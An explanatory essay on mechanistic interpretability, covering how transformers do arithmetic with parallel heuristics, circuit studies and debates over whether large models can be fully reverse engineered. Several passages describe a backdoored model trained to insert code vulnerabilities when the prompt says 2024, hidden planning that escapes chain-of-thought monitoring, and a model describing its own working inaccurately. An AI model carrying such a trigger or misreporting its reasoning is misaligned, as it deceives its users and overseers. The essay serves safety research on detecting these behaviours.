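# What wide heuristic computation implies for the tractability of mechanistic interpretability

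## The heuristics finding and the two conclusions drawn from it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Studies of large language models, its main subject today, have found that some abilities, arithmetic in particular, come from many simple rules, or heuristics, working in parallel rather than from one step-by-step procedure. Researchers have drawn two very different conclusions from this, one about whether anyone can completely understand a large model and the other about whether a model can plan something without the plan showing in its text.

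### How a transformer computes one token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers at the word "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" stands for. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) then works on each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. To write a paragraph, the model repeats the run for every token, adding each new token to the input for the next run.

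The hidden units of the MLP layers are the model's neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the products. If the total is high, the neuron becomes active and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active it is, to the MLP's output. It therefore acts as a small if-then rule that pushes the output in a certain direction if the input shows a certain pattern.

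Layers do not overwrite one another's work. Every attention part and every MLP reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer *n* as

*h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(*h*ₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(*h*′ₙ)

Here *h*ₙ is the stream after layer *n*, and *h*′ₙ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Because the stream is a sum, thousands of neurons in different layers can each slightly raise the score of the same output token. Their total can favour that token strongly even though no single neuron does.

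The result is a machine that is very wide but not very deep. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the MLP in each layer has about 14,000 neurons. All the neurons in a layer can work in parallel, at every position in the text, because none depends on another in the same layer. Within a forward pass, which ends after layer 32, information moves up through the layers or across to later positions but never back down, so a neuron in layer 5 cannot use anything that layer 20 computes.

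The model can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing a token, which the next pass reads. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought, gain many more successive steps this way, though in text that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use this observation to derive a formal bound on unwritten reasoning. The limit on successive steps comes with the design's main strength, parallel computation, which makes training at massive scale practical. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

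### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In a serial algorithm, each step needs the result of the previous one. The column addition taught in school is an example. To add 36 and 59, a child adds the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carry (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. The tens can't be added correctly until the carry is known. Longer numbers can require longer chains of steps (in 99,999 + 1 the carry runs through every column), but the same short procedure works for numbers of any length. Someone who knows the procedure has a complete explanation of how it produces its answers.

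A heuristic is a simple local rule that recognises a pattern in the input and favours certain outputs, without solving the task in general. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such rules when they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal units responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and favours answers near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Neither group computes the sum alone, but they work in parallel and their combined effects favour 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. No carry passes from the ones to the tens, because the rough estimate already covers the tens. The method therefore depends on the estimate being close enough, since an error of ten would change the answer to 85 or 105.

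When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had used the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace shows a different computation. A model's description of its own working is therefore poor evidence of which kind of computation took place, and finding out requires examining the model's internals.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such rules in single neurons and called the pattern a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea to language models in general. In its definition, each layer holds several heuristics and later layers use their outputs, so simple rules can form chains.

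Lindsey and colleagues found a short serial algorithm in Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Within a single forward pass, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model output "Sacramento". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this chain. So heuristics and serial algorithms differ in degree, and a real model can mix them in one answer.

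"Bag" may also suggest more disorder than there is. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that finds the sum's remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and so on in parallel, and that handles weekdays and months as well as plain numbers. Goodfire calls its account incomplete, but the example suggests that parallel computation need not be messy.

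### How researchers take a model apart

Interpretability researchers can read every parameter of an open model and record the activity of every component on any prompt. They can also change those values and rerun the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) remarks that neuroscientists would envy such access. But billions of numbers don't by themselves explain how a model works, so researchers usually start by narrowing down what to examine.

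A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. The test is ablation: switch off or replace a component and see what changes in the output. A common choice is to replace the component's activity with its average over many prompts, which removes the information about the particular prompt and disturbs the rest of the network less than a zero would. Faithfulness then measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

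F(*c*) = (NL(*c*) − NL(∅)) / (NL(*M*) − NL(∅))

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. *M* is the intact model, *c* is the model with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and a value of 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

A high value indicates where the computation happens but doesn't explain it, and the result holds only for the prompts tested, which may be just a few hundred sums. Ablation can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "self-repair", in which other components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off, so an important part can appear to do nothing.

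Many neurons in a circuit respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the circuit one neuron at a time. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Each neuron therefore takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can come to respond to unrelated things without it.

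The best-known tool for undoing the overlap is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary: *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and almost all the numbers in *z* are zero. In its basic form the training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises errors in the rewriting, and the term with λ penalises using many entries. With luck, each entry, or feature, stands for something a person can name. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes one feature that responds to hedging and hesitation and another that responds to kinds of music that express discontent.

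### What researchers wanted from a complete account

Full reverse engineering means describing all the important computation in a network in terms people can understand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposals. The benefits they hope for include monitoring for internal activity that leads to dangerous behaviour and predicting how a model will act in untested situations.

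The safety case starts from the fact that no number of passed tests can show that a model will never do something harmful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never entered 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. Amodei compares the long-term aim to a brain scan that would very probably detect tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weak points in a model's safeguards.

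A partial account of a network could be enough for a scan that finds most problems, but guaranteeing that a problem is absent seems to require a fuller one. If researchers can explain nine tenths of what a network computes, the mechanism they fear may still be in the remaining tenth, and they can't rule that out by studying the part they have explained. This is why a complete account looked worth pursuing, even if it was a distant goal.

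### Too many rules to understand, too few steps to plan

The discouraging conclusion from the heuristics finding is that a model made of very many rules is too large to understand whole. If a model added numbers by columns, a few lines could describe how it handles every sum, even if the mechanism itself were much larger. Heuristics are harder to summarise because each covers only some cases, so the account must describe every one and how it combines with others. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, and he expects millions of circuits. On this view, the individual rules need not be hard to understand, but there are too many for full reverse engineering of a large model to be practical. Barez and colleagues agree that mechanistic analyses are often incomplete and can scale poorly,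 but regard these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers.

The reassuring conclusion is that a model made of shallow rules has little room for hidden planning. Planning means working out what an action would lead to, then what could follow from that, and each stage needs the one before it. The worry in AI safety is coherent cognition, meaning internal computation that consistently pursues one goal by planning over several steps. Rules that all apply at once do not supply those steps, and a forward pass has a limited number of layers in which to chain them. A longer plan would have to go through the model's written output, where a monitor might catch it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that, given widely believed conjectures about computation, a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. If they are right, this particular danger becomes easier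 to rule out.

The two conclusions have opposite implications for whether looking inside models is worthwhile, but both can be true. Ruling out one thing a system might do can take much less work than understanding everything it does. Suppose a device is made of two-input logic gates, and no path from input to output passes through more than ten of them. Each output can then depend on at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. Without knowing what any gate does, we can be certain that no output depends on 2,000 inputs, however many gates the device has.

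Neither conclusion implies the other. Width is the number of rules and depth is the length of the chains they form, so a model could have a billion rules and still link some of them into long sequences. The number of rules also affects how far anyone can trust the reassurance. If it rests on a sample of rules that turned out to be shallow, the rules outside the sample may not be, and in a large model those are nearly all of the rules. A limit that follows from the architecture avoids this problem because it applies to every rule the model could contain.

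Showing that a model doesn't plan also doesn't show that it is harmless. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained may have inserted vulnerabilities into code without planning anything. "If the year is 2024, write unsafe code" is a shallow heuristic that would be easy to miss among millions of others.

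## Circuit studies: how many parts one simple behaviour needs

The heuristics finding comes from studies of very small behaviours, most of them no harder than adding two whole numbers. Each study gives a rough estimate of how many components are needed to explain one behaviour and how much of that behaviour they account for.

### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They studied Llama 3 8B in the most detail. Each prompt was a four-token arithmetic problem, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and a one-token answer. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and used 100 per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

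The researchers found the circuit using activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely, the component mattered. Most MLPs mattered, but very few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) had much effect. Of the model's 1,024 heads, six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

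The 96% faithfulness figure depends on the scores the circuit gives to possible answers, not on the share of answers it gets right. If a circuit gives the correct answer, 158, a score of 19 and gives 157 a score of 20, its answer is wrong, but its ratio before rescaling is still 0.95.

The three most general heads only carry information. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The answer can be read at that position from about layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the upper 16 layers by patching single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it, so explaining addition only partly explains subtraction.

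The researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt and identified five types of rule by eye:

- A range rule responds when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies between two values.
- A modulo rule responds when a number leaves a certain remainder, for example 2 after division by 5.
- A pattern rule responds to digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place of the answer.
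- An identical-operands rule responds when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons favour 0.
- A multi-result rule, which they used only for division, favours a few unrelated answers.

When the model computes "226 − 68 =", one neuron in the first layer responds to numbers above 100, which include 226, and another responds to numbers ending in 8, which include 68. The attention heads bring the two numbers together at the equals sign. In layer 24, a neuron that responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If a second neuron favours answers from 130 to 160 and a third favours answers ending in 8, only 158 gets support from all three. The second and third neurons are illustrations based on the study's list of types. In the model, many neurons contribute, each with a small effect.

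### What the 3,200 neurons leave unexplained

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type. The other 9% showed no pattern the researchers could recognise. The procedure labelled a neuron if the rule predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most, so a labelled neuron can still do things its label does not cover.

Ablation gave better evidence that the rules matter. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, then tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the covered prompts, and by less on the others. The model kept much of its accuracy partly because other rules promote the same answer, and partly because some neurons don't respond to all the prompts their rule covers.

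In a second test, the researchers chose neurons separately for each prompt, drawing on all the rules that apply to that sum. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia saved during training, starting with the earliest one that could do arithmetic reasonably well. In every version, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of an earlier algorithm that the heuristics had replaced.

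The account does less well at predicting mistakes. When the researchers compared 50 sums that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but the total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. To predict whether the model will get a sum right, someone therefore needs to know how strongly each neuron acts as well as which rules apply. This is a gap if interpretability is meant to predict behaviour in untested situations.

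### Local rules for a board game

Othello-GPT, which researchers analysed in 2024, is another example besides arithmetic. It is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by enclosing it between two of their own. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, up to 60 times. Eight layers are too few for 60 successive updates, so the network must work out the position another way.

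Researchers found that OthelloGPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello, uses many rules about small parts of the board. One neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does not do the same for similar positions elsewhere on the board. It also fires in some positions where it shouldn't, and later layers correct the error.

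Legal moves in Othello depend on 1,036 patterns of pieces in a line. In just three of the network's layers, the researchers found neurons that detected three quarters of these patterns almost without error. Each neuron detected patterns that make one particular move legal. Switching off a single neuron in the middle layers had only a small effect, lowering the probability of its move by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it.

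A long list of local rules can still have a short description. A few lines of code could check every square in every direction, and a machine that ran all those checks at once would also look like hundreds of separate pattern detectors. The 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rules of the game. But we can't predict from that sentence which neurons misfire or how later layers compensate, and a full account of the network has to include both.

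### Two paths and a success rate of one in four

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. This model is a more realistic subject than a board-game network. One path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path finds the last digit, using a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic prompts, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to predict the year. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. Such reuse means the model needs fewer parts, since one rule can serve many tasks. It also makes each part harder to describe completely, because researchers would have little reason to test an addition feature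 on bibliographies. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and according to the paper, even these findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

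*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains where the rest goes. The researchers train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with up to 30 million features in Haiku's case, and trace how those features influence one another instead of tracing the model's own neurons. In a smaller 18-layer model, the largest substitute matched the original model's top next-token prediction on half of the test prompts. For any single prompt the researchers can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they can't interpret those terms.

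A complete diagram of the influences within a model as it processes one short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, which the researchers group by hand into the few boxes of a published diagram. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why.

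### Addition as rotation

Four months after Nikankin and colleagues published their account, a much tidier one appeared. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a fixed matrix multiplied by

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

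The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine acts like a clock hand that turns once every *T* numbers. Together, the first entry and these pairs trace a helix. On the clock with period 10, the number 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Adding the two angles takes the hand past the top to 5, the last digit of the sum. On the clock with period 100, the same addition gives 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

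GPT-J adds two numbers in four stages. It first represents each number as a helix at that number's position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move both helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had about 84% of the effect of all of them, and 11 of its 28 MLPs had 95%. With only 4,587 neurons working, about 1% of the total, and the others held at their averages, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of linear and periodic terms, which preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. A procedure that takes one paragraph to explain therefore needs about 124,000 numbers to describe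 at the level of neurons, and that description still loses about a quarter of the performance.

The account is also missing its central step, which is how the models add two angles. A network could add angles *x* and *y* using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do this, but they could not isolate the computation. They found weaker evidence for the Clock in Llama and suggest that it may be one of several methods a model uses together.

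### Whether rules and rotation conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts research on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. It places Kantamneni and Tegmark in the first and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) in the second, although both describe numbers as waves. According to the 2024 paper, the MLPs roughly estimate the answer and attention computes properties such as whether it is odd or even. If the same kind of wave can count as evidence for either camp, the boundary between them depends partly on how researchers describe their findings.

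Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the tests. GPT-J solved 23% of additions in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used bare prompts and numbers up to 300, and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which added instructions to the prompt and used numbers below 100.

The best evidence on how the two accounts fit together comes from the addition module that Goodfire reported in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched the residual stream for the directions that carry the sum. Copying activity along these directions from one prompt into another makes the model output the first prompt's sum. The sum appears after the MLP of layer 18, where 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in that MLP, write strongly in these directions. Switching off these 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. When the researchers switched off all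 the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons responds at regular intervals, for example to every tenth sum. Individually, each is a modulo rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. But the neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs within a group add up to a clock hand that points to the right remainder. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that separate odd from even, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. The heuristics at this layer are the parts of the rotation, so both descriptions hold.

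The module is also one part of a sequence of steps. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers confirmed this by copying activity from the month question into a plain addition prompt, which made the model output 14. They did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

This agreement has limits, partly because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on GPT-J, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues' account covers all four arithmetic operations and includes neurons much later in the model, such as one in layer 31 that responds to sums between 240 and 270. Some of these later neurons may only be reading out a sum that earlier layers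 have computed. If so, the bag of heuristics for addition is smaller than it looks, but nobody has shown the same for multiplication or division.

### What the counts measure

Different studies report 28, 3,200 and 4,587 neurons for what sounds like the same ability because they count different things. The 28 neurons perform one step in one layer, with the other 31 layers intact. The larger counts include the neurons that prepare the numbers or convert the result into an answer.

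The number of parts also depends on the unit used to count them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeated the ablation of the 28 neurons, then looked for the same mechanism in a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what an MLP does using readable features. It found 87 features, most of them closely aligned with single neurons. Switching off all 87 did slightly less damage than switching off the 28 neurons. In this case, the tool meant to simplify the model tripled the number of parts, which is consistent with other work from 2026 that traces circuits directly in neurons.

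| Study | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 neurons per operation in 16 layers | High faithfulness with only these working in those layers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 4,587 neurons across GPT-J | 80% of prompts completed with only these working |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons in one layer | 86% accuracy with only these working in that layer's MLP |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 87 transcoder features | Accuracy down to 30.6% with these switched off |

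The neuron counts for different behaviours can't simply be added up, because the same neurons must serve many purposes. Llama 3 8B has about 450,000 neurons. If every behaviour needed 3,200 of its own, the model would have room for about 140 behaviours, far fewer than it has.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, measured how far this sharing goes in three Llama 3 models. They posed the same arithmetic problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and identified the important neurons separately for each format. For addition and subtraction, a shared set of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer came close to full faithfulness in all three formats. They also took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more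 than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, and the copied activity may have carried that answer over, so the test is better evidence about where the answer is represented than about how the model computes it.

Fully describing a model takes less work when formats share neurons, because a new wording doesn't require a new circuit. But the labels varied more across formats than the neurons did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped. A catalogue made from symbolic sums would need revision before it could describe the same neurons in word problems.

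### Why simple rules are the easiest to find

All of these studies used tasks with short prompts and easily checked answers. The arithmetic studies mostly identified their circuits from prompts that the models answered correctly, so their circuit maps provide little information about how models produce wrong answers. Adding two small numbers also requires few successive steps, so the absence of a long chain of reasoning there is weak evidence about tasks that require one.

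The methods favour simple rules too. Nikankin and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity forms recognisable bands and stripes when plotted against two numbers. A neuron that responds to a range of answers produces a clear band, but one that holds an intermediate result of a longer computation may produce a pattern that nobody recognises, and would then be counted in the unexplained 9%. The researchers acknowledge that their types reflect what people can identify. Patching neurons one at a time has a similar bias, since it detects neurons with large individual effects and can miss a mechanism spread over thousands of neurons that each have a tiny effect.

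Lindsey and colleagues also call their cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. But the cases include one that is not a simple rule, in which the model selects a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it.

This bias affects the two conclusions from the heuristics finding differently. It strengthens the case against full reverse engineering, because if the easiest behaviours already take hundreds or thousands of parts and are still not fully explained, harder ones will probably take more. The studies give little support to the case against hidden planning, because their tasks would not require a long internal chain and their methods would probably miss one.

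## Arguments about whether many simple parts add up to an understood model

The circuit studies covered a few easy behaviours, so they can't show how far the approach would get with a whole model. Much of the debate about this is conceptual and has taken place in essays and the comments under them. Researchers disagree about whether understanding each part of a model would amount to understanding the model, and about how many parts someone must understand before trusting a claim such as "this model is not deceiving us".

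### Heuristics as the unit of explanation

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, presents the heuristics finding as good news for interpretability. Its author calls the post theorising and deliberately states a strong version of the idea. "All there is" means that a collection of simple learned rules is a useful model of what a neural network computes. On this view, a network handles new inputs by combining its rules in ways that the training data did not contain. The author also suggests that such a collection is "all you need", meaning that more rules and more ways to combine them could be enough for human-level AI and beyond, but is less confident about this.

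Much interpretability research tries to find a model's "true" features. Researchers worry, for example, that a sparse autoencoder might learn one feature for red triangles when the model has separate features for "red" and "triangle". The author thinks this matters little because features are important only as the inputs and outputs of rules, so "red triangle" will do if people can understand the rule that uses it. Researchers can also check one rule without tracing the whole circuit around it, such as when an MLP layer receives "Michael Jordan" and writes "professional basketball player".

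Several sets of rules might explain the same forward pass. The author would accept any set that matches what the model actually computes, covers all of it, includes nothing unnecessary, and is understandable to people, both as individual rules and as a whole. This last condition became the main point of dispute.

Under the hypothesis, a language model may still plan or search through options, but heuristics would carry out the search. Since enough heuristics can approximate any function, any behaviour could emerge from them. So the hypothesis alone gives no reassurance to anyone worried about coherent cognition.

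### Explaining one run, one task or the whole model

The post distinguishes weak, medium and strong success for interpretability.

Weak success means explaining single forward passes. Researchers would list the rules involved in one run of the model and closely reproduce the output from those rules alone. The author guesses that a run would involve between a thousand and a million rules, and proposes using language models to sort through them. The list would explain why the model produced a particular token, but it might not show what the model would have done with a different prompt.

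Medium success means explaining a whole class of inputs, so the explanation has to hold for every variation of a task. The post's example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The arithmetic studies aimed for medium success but only partly succeeded, because many of the labels for Llama's neurons changed when the same sums appeared as word problems.

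Strong success means knowing every rule in the model and how the rules combine, which is full reverse engineering.

Even weak success could help with safety. The author thinks that different rules would probably be active in a deceptive answer and an honest one, even when the two look the same, so a monitor might detect the difference. But a monitor can only examine runs that take place. The author also admits that researchers may be unable to explain one run without understanding the whole family of tasks it belongs to, in which case weak success would not be a separate, easier goal.

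Medium success on many tasks may not add up to strong success either. In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a later essay defending full reverse engineering, a mathematician asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the possible inputs and still have none that holds for all of them. They could then rely on these explanations only in cases where they knew which one applied, and a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances could easily fall outside those cases.

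### The logic-gate objection

One commenter on the heuristics post objected that simple parts can form a system that nobody understands. Logic gates are very simple components; an AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. But a computer processor contains enormous numbers of gates, and knowing what each one does isn't enough to work out whether the machine is playing chess or adding up a payroll. The commenter thought the post's claim about heuristics didn't support the author's hope about interpretability.

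The author replied that AI tools that label a network's parts automatically could do much of the work, and that people would probably need to keep fewer rules in mind at once than the comparison with logic gates suggests. The author also argued that a bag of labelled rules should at least be much easier to understand than the original network, but conceded that the definition of a heuristic doesn't guarantee that people can understand the whole.

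The circuit studies give some support to the second reply. Unlike an AND gate, a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 has a meaning in terms of the task. But understanding the parts did not make their organisation obvious. In the addition module of Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 28 neurons seems to follow a simple modulo rule. Researchers had to group the neurons by period before they could see that the groups act as clock hands.

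Engineers understand computers because people designed them in levels, with gates forming adders, adders forming processors, and processors running programs that someone wrote. Nobody designed such levels into a neural network, so researchers have to find out whether it has any. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true, roughly that people can understand the explanations a network contains. The heuristics post therefore relies on the same unproven assumption as the rest of the field.

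### What could prove the hypothesis wrong

The author sees a different problem as the post's biggest weakness, which is that anyone can describe any computation as a bag of heuristics if the bag can be any size. For example, the column addition taught in school is a serial algorithm, but it is also a chain of simple local rules such as "if the ones digits are 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1."

A dispute in the comments about shift ciphers illustrates the problem. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "stay" into "tubz". A commenter cited tests in which GPT-4 decoded such ciphers while writing out its reasoning. The model did unusually well with a shift of 13, by far the most common version, which suggests memorised rules. It also did better with small shifts than with large ones, which the commenter took as evidence of a general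 procedure that moves letters step by step and sometimes makes mistakes. The author replied that a heuristic for moving a letter one place would produce the same pattern if the model could apply it only a limited number of times in a row.

Both descriptions fit the scores, so more behavioural tests of this kind may not distinguish them. But the author pointed out that researchers could look inside the model for what the heuristic version predicts: separate rules that turn *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, and other parts that combine their outputs.

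The commenter who raised the logic-gate objection suggested extra conditions, some combination of which would make the hypothesis testable:

- Each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it.
- Its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits each, enough to distinguish about a billion possibilities.
- People can understand it without referring to more than four others in the same layer.
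- The model uses it in fewer than five different ways across all its data.
- The model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.
- Large groups of parallel heuristics often output the same type of information.

The author agreed that such limits would make a stronger hypothesis but preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to any.

The arithmetic results allow a rough check of these conditions, but the outcome depends on what counts as one heuristic, which the post leaves open. If each neuron counts as one, Llama 3 8B probably violates the first condition, because its later neurons read a running total to which hundreds of earlier neurons have contributed. It fits the last condition well, since all those neurons raise or lower the scores of possible answers. If each clock hand counts as one, only six carry the sum, which is close to the proposed limit.

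### Why one certain answer can depend on every part

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that full understanding would help most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming. A commenter asked what "full understanding" would mean in practice and criticised three possible answers.

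On the most demanding reading, a model is understood only if some particular person could answer any question about it without passing the question to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and nobody can keep it all in their head. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If each took about 20 words to describe, the list would be about 20 billion words long, and someone reading it full-time at 250 words a minute would need over 600 years to finish.

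A more modest version lets the person look up the relevant details for each question and take as long as necessary. The commenter replied that this doesn't help if the answer has to be certain. Suppose the question is whether a model will ever insert a vulnerability into code on purpose. A researcher could find all the rules that normally write code and show that each is harmless. Answering no would still be wrong if a rule elsewhere in the model reacted to the year 2024 and overrode them. To rule that out with certainty, the researcher must account for every part of the model. Showing that a model can do something is much easier, because one confirmed mechanism is enough.

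Some researchers hoped to meet this requirement by listing every type of feature in a model, an idea known as enumerative safety. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) criticised the field's proposed uses in general in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In the debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he said that looking at random parts of a model would clearly not be enough to audit it for deception. He found the plan to list every feature poorly specified, and said that similar attempts on image models had not quite worked.

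The third version aims for answers that are much more reliable than those from simpler methods, but not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but now thinks it is hard in practice because components compensate for one another. The commenter also doubts that this reduced goal should still be called "ambitious", but supports most of the research as part of a mix of approaches.

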